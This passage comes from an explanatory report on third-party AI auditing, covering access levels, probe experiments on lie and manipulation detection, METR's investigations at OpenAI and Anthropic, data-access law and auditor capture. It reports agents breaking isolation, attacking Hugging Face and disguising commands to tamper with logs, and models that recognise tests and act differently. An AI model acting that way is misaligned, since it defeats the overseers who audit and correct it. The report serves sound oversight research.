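| Rotterdam | only after the city released the model | the score of a similar person | as many as the journalists chose to run | no |
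| Philadelphia tip | only to the website's operator | none | one | no |
| Hiring filter that scores skills | no, only the employer's reply | pass rates by age | yes, but in company records | rarely |

The number of cases a watchdog needs to detect a harm depends on what it can compare each output against. One image was enough to show that Grok would undress a woman without her consent, because the original photograph showed what she had been wearing. Auditing a hiring filter takes thousands of applicants, because no one knows which of them the filter should have passed.

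Harms can also become harder to detect after a watchdog reports them. When X restricted Grok's public account but not the app, it stopped many harmful images but also moved part of the remaining problem out of public view. A later fall in public images would therefore not prove that people were making fewer harmful images overall.

Some of these obstacles are easier to remove than others. Applicants who are notified that software will score their applications know what to complain about, although such notices proved hard to find under Local Law 144. If AI agents identified themselves whenever they submitted a form, a website's operator could search for every message from a particular company's models, but in Philadelphia this would have helped only if someone had looked through the spam. To detect harms that appear only in a company's totals, outsiders need access to those totals.

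### Whether exposure changes what companies do

None of these cases can show how much exposure alone changed a company's behaviour, because none had a randomly chosen control group. The follow-up to Gender Shades comes closest. Birhane and colleagues studied what happened after many AI audits, but a redesign after an audit may have had other causes, such as a lawsuit or a planned update. The experiment on appeals about Chinese factories did assign publicity at random, but its result may not apply to companies that would have to retrain a model.

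A similar experiment on AI would be difficult because only a few companies make the most widely used systems. Researchers could instead randomise faults. Suppose testers find 200 faults in popular chatbots, report all of them privately to the makers, and publish a random half. If the makers fix 30 per cent of the unpublished faults and 50 per cent of the published ones within three months, a gap that large would occur by chance only about 4 times in 1,000.

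To measure how much publicity leads companies to repair faults, testers could publish half of the faults they find and compare repair rates between the two halves. They would have to exclude faults too dangerous to publish, so the result would not apply to those. A company might also repair a whole class of faults after seeing one published example, which would fix some of the unpublished faults too and make publicity look less effective than it was. Testers would need to check each repair with new inputs, because a company could block the exact question they had published and leave the fault in place.

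## How much access an auditor needs

How much access an auditor needs depends on what the auditor wants to find out. Outsiders could audit a hiring filter far more easily if they could see its scores, and with the maker's records they might not need to send test applications at all.

### Levels of access

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, which pass an input through a series of layers. Each layer does calculations on the previous layer's results using weights, which are numbers the system learned in training. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. An auditor may see all of this or only the final answer.

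| Access | What the auditor gets | What it could show about a hiring filter |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | inputs and outputs | whether two applications that differ only in age get different results |
| Grey-box | some internal information, such as the raw score behind a decision | how close a rejected applicant came to passing |
| White-box | weights, intermediate calculations and the ability to retrain the model | whether the filter infers age from other details |
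| Documents and data | code, training data, results of the maker's own tests | whether the maker knew about a problem |
| Logs | records of what the system did in use | pass rates among real applicants |
| Staff | answers to questions | why the maker left a known problem alone |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls access to information about how a developer built, tested and deployed a system "outside-the-box access", which roughly covers the last three rows. An auditor can have this kind of access without the others. For example, someone who reads a company's internal test results may be unable to query the model.

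### The case against relying on black-box access

As far as the public knew when Casper and colleagues wrote their paper, outside audits of the leading private models had relied on black-box access and a few documents. Casper and colleagues gave several reasons why this was not enough.

A model can receive far more inputs than anyone could try, so auditors have to guess where the faults might be. They can prove that a fault exists by querying the model, but they can't rule out faults this way, however many queries they run. Black-box access also hides which part of a system produced a result. A chatbot may refuse a dangerous request because the model has learned to refuse or because a filter blocked the answer, and the auditor can't test the two separately.

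White-box access lets an auditor search for faults more directly. The auditor can calculate how small changes to the input would alter the output, and use this to find inputs that make the model fail. These include inputs that look like gibberish, which a person would be unlikely to try. The auditor can also briefly retrain the model on a few examples. If a harmful ability comes back, the developer had suppressed it without removing it.

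Casper and colleagues use the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, to show the value of reading a model's internal calculations. Suppose an auditor suspects that a chatbot adapts its answers to the user's politics. With queries alone, the auditor can only report that many attempts produced no example. If the internal calculations contain no information about whether the user is conservative or liberal, that is much stronger evidence against the suspicion, because the model cannot adapt to information that it doesn't represent. However, the methods for reading these calculations are still imperfect.

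This argument is mostly a survey of techniques, so it shows that deeper access allows more tests but not how much better the audits become. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* instead treats black-box access as the necessary minimum. Black-box testing shows how the system really behaves, works on any kind of model, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The two positions are compatible, since black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient.

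### Measuring what each resource adds

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) quantify how much access an auditor needs. They also consider queries and computing power, because an auditor who can't see inside a model might make up for that with more of either.

Their experiments replace the human auditor with a probe, a small neural network that they train to do one audit task. In their notation

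ψ̂ = h(S)

where S is everything the auditor can see, h is the probe, and ψ̂ is its estimate of the thing the auditor wants to know, such as the gap between two groups' pass rates. The researchers train the probe on cases where they know the right answer and then test it on new ones.

They varied three resources: access, data and computing power. Access started with the model's output, then added the raw score or the probabilities behind it, then hidden layers one at a time, working back from the output towards the input. Data was the number of queries. Computing power was the size of the probe, measured by its number of parameters (adjustable numbers). They trained and tested probes for every combination of the three, 64 times each, and drew contour lines through the combinations that performed equally well.

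| | Fairness gap | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the probe must find | the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups | whether the developer reported the model's real answer or its answer to a different input | whether a language model's reply is a lie |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
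| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Size of the probe | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | about 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |
| Measure of success | average error of the estimate | AUROC | AUROC |

AUROC measures how well a probe separates manipulated answers from honest ones. It is the chance that the probe gives a random manipulated answer a higher suspicion score than a random honest one. Random guessing gets an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gets 1.

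### Results of the three simulated audits

For the fairness gap, data and computing power mattered more than access. A larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. An error of 0.05 means estimating a gap of 8 percentage points as 3 or 13. Goyal and colleagues explain that the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain the information the auditor needs.

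The results were different for detecting manipulated answers, which the simulated developer produced by running the model on a similar input that led to the opposite decision and reporting that result instead. It chose the substitute input so that the model was about equally confident in both decisions. When the probe had access only to the decisions, it scored about 0.50 regardless of how much data or computing power it had. Adding the raw score raised this by 0.08 on average. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05.

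These gains raise the average to only about 0.69, so even with access to every layer, a typical probe would rank an honest answer as more suspicious than a dishonest one about three times in ten. More data helped up to about 100 queries per model, and larger probes rarely helped.

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used transcripts in which language models had judged whether statements were true. In some, the model had instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if a model with those instructions gave a wrong answer about a statement that it judged correctly without them. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

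The hidden layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. An auditor looking for lies of this kind would therefore get most of the benefit from seeing that layer alone. The exception was Mistral, whose probe kept improving as deeper layers became visible. Full access raised the score by 0.21 for Mistral but only 0.08 for Gemma, where the text of the reply was already enough to detect most lies.

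The probes did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When the models lied by giving a different answer under pressure than in neutral conditions, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance. More data often worsened results on unfamiliar kinds of lies, and more access did so for some kinds, perhaps because the probes had overfitted to one kind of lie. An auditor who tested a lie detector only on the kinds of lies it was trained on would greatly overestimate how well it works.

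### The exchange rate between access and data

Where a contour line runs from "much access, little data" to "little access, much data", an auditor can trade one for the other. Goyal and colleagues call this an exchange rate. Their average scores for lie detection show how it works:

| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

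Thirty times as much data almost made up for the lack of access to internal calculations. A developer that refused to reveal them could therefore give the auditor many more transcripts instead, with little loss to the audit. Replacing access with data is even easier when measuring the fairness gap, because access adds so little there. It is not possible for manipulated answers if the auditor sees only decisions, since the audit then did no better than chance with any amount of data.

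Goyal and colleagues conclude that audit rules should specify access, data and computing power together, based on each audit's purpose. New York City's auditors, who calculate pass rates, would gain more from complete data on real applicants than from access to a tool's weights.

The sizes of these effects may not carry over to real audits. The small classifiers had only five inputs and learned from artificial data. To train the probe for fairness gaps, the researchers used more than 1,000 models whose gaps they already knew, and no real auditor has such a collection. The language models were realistic in size, but they had been instructed to tell most of their lies. A better method might do more with the same resources, so the results are a lower limit on what an auditor could achieve. The experiments left out weights, training data and retraining, which are central to Casper and colleagues'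 argument.

In an exercise that Goyal and colleagues cite, auditors had to discover a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a language model. A team with the weights and training data found it, while a team that could only send queries did not. This was a single exercise with a handful of teams, but the result is consistent with the idea that access matters most when the auditor doesn't know what to look for.

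### When the firm controls the answers

The fairness result holds only if the system treats the auditor's queries like any others. The hiring filter discussed earlier passes 20 per cent of younger applicants and 12 per cent of older ones, a ratio of 0.6. If its maker can recognise the auditor's test applications, the maker could handle them differently and pass 20 and 19 per cent. The auditor would then find a ratio of 0.95, and would only measure that false ratio more precisely by sending ten times as many queries. Volkswagen similarly sold diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and reduced pollution until the test was over.

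Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the tests can correct the model's behaviour on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Test results can also mislead auditors without anyone at the firm intending it, because some language models can recognise a test and may behave differently during one.

Like a mystery shopper, an auditor can send tests that look like ordinary use from accounts the firm cannot identify. This makes it harder for the firm to recognise the tests and treat them differently. Campaign groups and journalists have this advantage over an auditor with an official login. The method fails when the firm must set up the access itself, as with a model it uses only internally.

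An auditor has to verify that the audited system is the one in use. The firm could compute a digital fingerprint of the tested version, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. An inspector could later compare this with the fingerprint of the version that serves customers. The auditor would also need access to the surrounding software, since a filter or a set of instructions can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. With access to logs, the auditor can also compare the answers given to testers with those given to ordinary users.

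Seeing a model's internal calculations helps an auditor because the developer would have to fake many layers that fit together, not just one answer. But if the developer's computers supply those layers, the auditor is still trusting the developer. To verify the results fully, the auditor would have to run the model on equipment it controls or watch the developer run it.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, on hacking exercises. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Goyal and colleagues, California's frontier AI law did not require OpenAI to report this because it covers only narrowly defined "critical safety incidents".

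OpenAI invited three researchers to investigate, two from the evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their access in unusual detail. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits and agreed in advance on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together and, at OpenAI's request, whether the exercises themselves contributed.

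The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether its planned fixes would be enough. It also excluded anything after 13 July, when the investigation period ended, although agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after that date. The investigators could therefore explain the attack well but could not say whether it was likely to happen again.

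OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. Nine OpenAI researchers also answered questions. They could not query the main model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, or search OpenAI's systems themselves.

The repeat visits were important because the first set of transcripts was incomplete. OpenAI initially supplied about 285, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the gap, it provided a broader set of 1,196. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the transcript that had produced each one. This convinced them that they had the transcripts of agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the message board. An auditor who depends on a firm for data can use such cross-checks to spot gaps, although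 here OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts.

The investigators also needed data and computing power. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse them. OpenAI raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (words or parts of words) a minute. But they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made errors that they sometimes took a while to notice, and they could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately.

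The agents had also tried to tamper with the evidence, disguising at least one command as a different one in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot, but they show that even complete logs may need checking when the system under audit can write to them.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and removed details of how the main model was trained and used. METR states that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). The investigators had not seen that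 account beforehand and could not check its claims.

### What METR learned from Anthropic's private report

METR's review of Anthropic relied on documents instead of raw records. The reviewers read the internal version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which Anthropic published in redacted form in August 2026. The report argues, among other things, that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have dangerous hidden abilities and that monitoring would probably prevent catastrophic harm from most kinds of misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that the developers did not intend.

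Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk from models in use in July was probably low. But they thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that the company had withheld from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

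Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on Anthropic's internal report, so they could find weak arguments and unflattering examples in it, but not problems that Anthropic had missed or left out. By contrast, the investigators at OpenAI had plenty of raw evidence but only seven questions. Anthropic could have vetoed the review by Jurkovic and colleagues or redacted any part of it but did neither, though METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

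A longer assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research followed in November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. They also saw internal data on computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

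Access to the private report again made a difference. Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate for the speedup of just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

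Deeper access did not give the public more evidence. METR could publish its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but they cannot check METR's reasoning.

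### Researchers' rights under Article 40

All these reviewers needed an invitation, but in the European Union, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives some outsiders a legal right to data from the large platforms and search engines that must have yearly audits.

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to get data from platforms. Researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, can ask a platform for data that is already public, such as posts and view counts, to study risks to society. For internal data, they must apply to a national regulator, which checks that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests and can protect the data. If the regulator approves, it orders the platform to provide the data. The platform can object that this would endanger security or trade secrets, but it must then propose an alternative.

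A right to data can take years of enforcement to become useful. Researchers could not request internal data until 29 October 2025, when the European Commission's detailed rules took effect. Most enforcement so far has concerned public data, which should be easier to obtain. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had burdensome procedures that often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

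Article 40 also leaves out many watchdogs and many systems, such as hiring software or a city's welfare-fraud model. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) points out that the EU's AI Act gives researchers and campaign groups no comparable right. It calls for giving outsiders access to models and data, at least for high-risk systems, and for extending the platform rules to investigative journalists and non-governmental organisations. Journalists like those who exposed Rotterdam's model usually cannot use Article 40 to get internal data, because they do not normally belong to a research organisation.

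### Proposals for a safe harbour

Outsiders who rely on black-box testing face a legal risk. Many companies' terms of use forbid automated data collection or attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and a tester may need to do either. The company can then close the tester's account or sue. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over research that used data collected from the platform. A judge dismissed the case in 2024, but a smaller group might have given up before then.

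*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI developers make two promises. A legal safe harbour would commit them not to sue people who test their models in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. A technical safe harbour would protect these testers from losing their accounts, for example by letting universities or other independent bodies vouch for them.

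The main difficulty is that a researcher and a criminal may send the same dangerous request, and the company cannot tell which of them means harm. Approving researchers in advance would help, but someone other than the company must do it, or the company could turn away its critics. A company's promise also cannot protect researchers from prosecution or from lawsuits by third parties, so that protection would require legislation. And although a safe harbour makes black-box testing safer, testers still see only the system's outputs.

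### Trade secrets, privacy and security

Companies have good reasons to limit access. A model's weights are very expensive to train, and a thief who copied them could remove the safeguards. Logs contain users' conversations and applicants' personal details. Even query access carries risks. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used it to extract training data, work out features of a model's design or train a rival model on its answers.

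Casper and colleagues reply that an auditor can inspect a model without taking a copy. The developer could let auditors run tests on its computers through an interface that never releases the weights, or give them a mock model for developing tests before they run them on the real one. Auditors who need unrestricted access could work in a secure room at the company, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors work inside nuclear facilities. Confidentiality contracts and legal penalties, which already bind financial auditors, could discourage auditors from disclosing what they remember.

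These safeguards are incomplete. Some combinations of internal information would let an auditor reconstruct the weights, and nobody has yet worked out how to design an interface that is both flexible and secure. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest letting the developer object to a particular request and having someone else decide. They also note that developers regularly try to recruit each other's researchers, who may carry more secrets to a competitor than an auditor would.

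Privacy objections apply mainly to logs, and an auditor can often work with logs after the firm has removed names and contact details. But the firm must keep the fields the auditor needs. Removing ages from a hiring log, for example, protects applicants' privacy but makes it impossible to audit for age bias.

Companies have also argued that auditors don't need deeper access. While lobbying on the AI Act in 2021, Google said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Later experiments by Goyal and colleagues give it some support for fairness gaps, where outputs contain nearly all the information that matters, but contradict it when a company manipulates its answers. A firm that wants to keep its system's internals private therefore has a stronger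 case if it can prove by other means that its answers are genuine.

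## Expertise and capture in third-party AI auditing

An auditor with full access to an AI system still has to understand it. Few people can interpret a model's internal calculations or judge whether a developer's tests were sound. Many people with these skills have worked for the developers, or depend on them for models, computing power or money. Hiring these experts can therefore make an auditor more capable but less independent.

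### What other high-risk industries suggest

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine audit regimes, mostly American, in fields such as civil aviation, medical software, company accounts and the cyber security of nuclear plants. It divides an audit into three steps: developing the tests, collecting the evidence and judging it. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the security evidence, and the public body only checks the auditors.

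Public bodies did more of the work where information was sensitive, a firm's claims were costly to verify, risks were uncertain, outsiders could suffer serious harm, or a few firms dominated the market. Advanced AI has most of these features, so Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies themselves run safety-critical tests of models, especially those that need grey-box or white-box access. Private auditors under public oversight could handle black-box tests and audits of a company's security and governance.

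A public auditor would need extensive access to models and facilities for this work, and funding from both taxpayers and industry fees. In a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU, it might need hundreds of staff, though Stein and colleagues call their staffing estimates rough. They studied how industries divide the work but did not measure how well each arrangement performs, so the pattern is a weak guide to what would work best for AI.

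### The means of a public institute, a city agency and a campaign group

The UK's AI Security Institute tests the most powerful models before their release. It has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, which is a substantial number for a single country by Stein and colleagues' estimate. In October 2026 the British government announced a further £120 million for the institute, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

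The AI Security Institute mostly does research. It recently measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones at hacking, and found a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Such research takes great expertise, but it differs from checking whether a company has obeyed a rule and penalising it if not.

By contrast, New York City's consumer and worker protection agency can bring cases and impose penalties, but its budget of about $78.5 million has to cover everything from delivery workers' pay to used cars. The British institute spends all of its £66 million (about $89 million) on advanced AI.

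Under Stein and colleagues' division of labour, private auditors could test hiring software while the city only supervised them. The city would then need fewer experts, but it would still need some, since the city agency apparently missed most of the problems that the state comptroller's staff found in the same published audits.

Campaign groups' budgets vary too much for any one to be typical, but two earlier cases show how much the costs of investigations can differ. The volunteer programme that tested Chinese waterways for 15 months cost $103,500. The three researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents used free computing worth about four times as much in six days. A campaign group can recruit many people to collect evidence that anyone can recognise, such as dirty water or a missing notice, but it can rarely pay to analyse thousands of long transcripts. A company that offers the computing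 for free can also withdraw it.

### Who controls an evaluation

Skilled evaluators may still be unable to run a test without someone else's permission. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, developed a framework for studying this problem. They call it PAAI, after its four parts:

- Power: who decides what to test and how to score it (design authority), and who controls the computing power, data, funding and models (infrastructure authority).
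- Access: on what terms the evaluator can use those resources, and for how long.
- Adequacy: whether the evaluation is rigorous and suits the place where people will use the system.
- Independence: whether the evaluator can choose what to test, publish the results and continue the work without needing anyone's approval.

Adan and colleagues applied the framework to twelve African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. The two kinds of authority gave four possible arrangements:

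| | Evaluator controls at least part of the infrastructure | Others control the infrastructure, or the evaluator has none |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator controls the design | constrained independence (3 projects) | dependent innovation (5 projects) |
| Others control all or part of the design | execution without design (no projects) | extractive collaboration (4 projects) |

A study of fetal ultrasound software was an extractive collaboration. Hospitals in five African countries supplied scans from 120 patients, and ten of their clinicians and researchers became co-authors for collecting the images. Researchers in Barcelona designed the study and did all the analysis. They needed only one ordinary graphics card, so the cost of hardware does not explain why the African hospitals were left out of the analysis.

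Masakhane, an African research community, designed Uhura to test language models in six African languages. It ran the test on commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic, using free credits from OpenAI. The researchers published independently, but they saw only the models' inputs and outputs and depended on access that either company could have ended.

Only two projects reached a high level of independence, and both used modest resources. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, studied speech recognition with about 20 hours of processor time that a foundation grant paid for. South African universities built a collection of more than 115,000 tweets for testing how well models recognise sentiment, using their own computers, paid cloud services and volunteers, with no outside funding.

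Projects that controlled the design but not the infrastructure had at most partial independence. This is partly true by definition, as Adan and colleagues acknowledge, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. They also treat a foundation's grant as the evaluator's own resource, since the foundation cannot withdraw it midway, but treat company credits as only partly the evaluator's own. That is reasonable for a single project, but over several years a foundation also has some power over the evaluator because it can refuse to renew the grant.

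### Three joint tests by national institutes

A lack of money alone could explain the African pattern. To check this, Adan and colleagues examined three joint tests by an international network of government AI institutes, most of them from rich countries. The network tested models on existing benchmarks in November 2024, and on safety in ten languages and on cyber security in February 2025. It tested AI agents in July 2025.

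The report on the first test names only the institutes that led it, from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore. The reports on the two later tests describe the other members' roles too:

| Institute | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | led and ran models | led and ran models |
| United Kingdom | led and ran models | led and ran models |
| Japan | led and ran models | other work only |
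| Australia | ran models | ran models |
| France | other work only | ran models |
| South Korea | other work only | ran models |
| EU AI Office | other work only | ran models |
| Canada | other work only | other work only |
| Kenya | other work only | other work only |
| United States | other work only | did not take part |

The institutes that led each test also ran the models. Kenya's role grew from annotating and analysing answers in Kiswahili to writing ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring instructions. Among the institutes that contributed substantially to the design of the agent test but did not lead it, only Kenya did not run models.

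Canada has no recorded model runs either, so national income does not fully explain the division. The published reports do not show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a bigger role or did unreported work.

Control over scoring matters because automated scorers make mistakes. In the agent test, they disagreed with human reviewers in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the scoring model, and usually most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 10 per cent of prompts in each of two languages. If the scorer misjudges 5 per cent of both safe and unsafe answers in one language, it will report 14 per cent as unsafe. If it misjudges 20 per cent of each in the other, it will report 26 per cent. The model would look almost twice as dangerous in the second language, although it behaves the same in both.

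Adan and colleagues note that the scorers did worst in the languages of people with the least control over those scorers, though they do not claim that one caused the other. The multilingual test fits this pattern less well, because its scorer disagreed with reviewers most often in Japanese, in 18.9 per cent of cases, although Japan had helped to lead the test. A country that controls its own scoring can correct it, even though control does not guarantee that the scoring will be good.

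Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint test lead one part of it, including the scoring, and have direct access to the models under a written, multi-year agreement. They also recommend that participants be able to publish separately and keep using the tests they helped build. Under these conditions, Kenya's institute could rerun its fraud tasks when a company releases a new model, without waiting for another joint test.

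### Influence and the opportunity for it

An audit is captured when the organisation being audited controls it. In Indonesia, neighbourhood heads seem to have done this by choosing which villagers received comment forms. An AI company can do it by controlling the auditor's questions, the people the auditor consults, what the auditor may publish, or the auditor's future access or funding.

This kind of control gives a company an opportunity to influence findings. Showing that the company did so requires stronger evidence, such as findings that change when the company's control changes. The Gujarat experiment produced such evidence, because the same audit firms reported more pollution at plants that could not choose their auditor. No comparable evidence exists for AI, though some cases come closer than others.

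OpenAI's agreement with the researchers who investigated its agents' attack on Hugging Face excluded the question of whether OpenAI's planned fixes would be enough, so the report has no finding on that. This shows that OpenAI influenced what the investigation covered, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI changed the answers to the remaining questions.

The evidence that consultation leads to capture is weaker. In June 2025, according to NIST, the US Commerce Secretary told the agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to help industry develop voluntary standards. Companies can therefore help shape the standards that auditors may later test them against, though there is good reason to involve them because they know their systems best. The instruction alone shows only that companies have an opportunity to influence the standards. Drafts that became weaker in line with companies' requests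 would be evidence that they had used it.

Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed, which shows that an audited company can have control over what its auditor publishes. The redactions limited what the public could check but apparently did not change METR's main conclusions.

Uhura received free credits from OpenAI. Researchers on projects like this must apply again if they want more, and OpenAI decides whether to grant them, which could discourage the researchers from publishing results that embarrass the company. Uhura also had several co-authors who worked for OpenAI, but there is no evidence that either connection altered the results.

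Funding raises the same question about research on how audits should work. Google supported *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), a report by the British security think tank RUSI on how much access outsiders should have to AI models. Google makes such models, so it has an interest in the answer. RUSI disclosed the support and stated that the report's views were not necessarily Google's, but readers still cannot tell whether the report would have reached different conclusions without that support.

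Evaluators that depend on developers for access do sometimes criticize them publicly. METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring system for three weeks in July and August 2026, and METR reported vulnerabilities in the version it had examined, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had fixed those affecting the system in use, which METR had not checked. An evaluator that publishes some criticism may still withhold more.

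### Government bodies under the same standard

The UK's AI Security Institute is publicly funded but still has ties to AI companies. Jade Leung, who used to lead OpenAI's governance team, became its vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Other leaders of the institute have come from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it has a research agreement with Google DeepMind.

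EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will also give a new British biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in resources between them. The government is investing £100 million in the laboratory. The companies' contribution could make the government less willing to offend them, even though it does not go to the institute that tests their models.

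These ties show only that companies could influence the institute. The institute would struggle to test frontier models without people who have worked on them, and former employees may know best where a company's weaknesses are. To check for actual influence, the government could ask a second team with no such ties to repeat a random sample of the institute's tests and see whether the institute was more lenient towards its partners' models.

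Politicians can influence a public body more openly. The memo instructing staff at the US employment regulator to close most cases of unintentional discrimination changed the outcome of those cases. The instruction came from within the government, and there is no evidence that AI companies asked for it.

### The biases of campaign groups

Campaign groups have their own biases, because they need donors and attention and can choose whom to examine. The Mozilla Foundation's 2021 study of YouTube shows that the effect of funding can be hard to predict. Google, which owns YouTube, provided most of Mozilla's revenue by paying to be the default search engine in the Firefox browser, but Firefox also competes with Google's Chrome. Mozilla therefore had reasons both to spare Google and to attack it. The study it published was critical, but neither motive proves that the findings were wrong.

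A need for publicity could affect how a group defines a harm. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) used a broader definition of a sexualised image than *The New York Times*, which partly explains its higher estimate for Grok. This difference does not show that CCDH chose its definition to attract attention, and newspapers also benefit from striking numbers. Both published their definitions, so readers can judge the totals.

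The choice of targets affects which faults the public hears about. Gender Shades, for example, did not test Amazon or Kairos, whose error rates were also high in a later study. An honest test of one company can still mislead people who assume its untested competitors are better. Watchdogs could reduce this by drawing targets at random from a published list of similar products and publishing good results as well as bad ones.

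### Lawsuits and visa bans

Companies and governments can also make outside scrutiny risky for the people who do it. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) in 2023, alleging that the group had collected data in breach of X's terms and used it selectively to scare off advertisers. CCDH said that Elon Musk, X's owner, was trying to silence criticism. A judge dismissed the case in 2024, concluding that X was punishing the group for its speech, and X appealed.

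In December 2025 the US State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans, including CCDH's head, Imran Ahmed, and the two leaders of HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused the five of organised efforts to make American platforms censor views they opposed. HateAid's leaders called the bans an act of repression. Ahmed, who lives legally in the United States, went to court, and a judge temporarily blocked the government from detaining him.

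Neither measure stopped CCDH, which published its estimate of Grok's images a month after the visa announcement. The effect on others is harder to observe, because there is no record of the studies that smaller groups decide not to start. Foreign researchers in the United States have more to lose from a visa ban than an American newspaper does.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

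Outside auditors also depend on employees willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, all from its safety team. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's own investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact.

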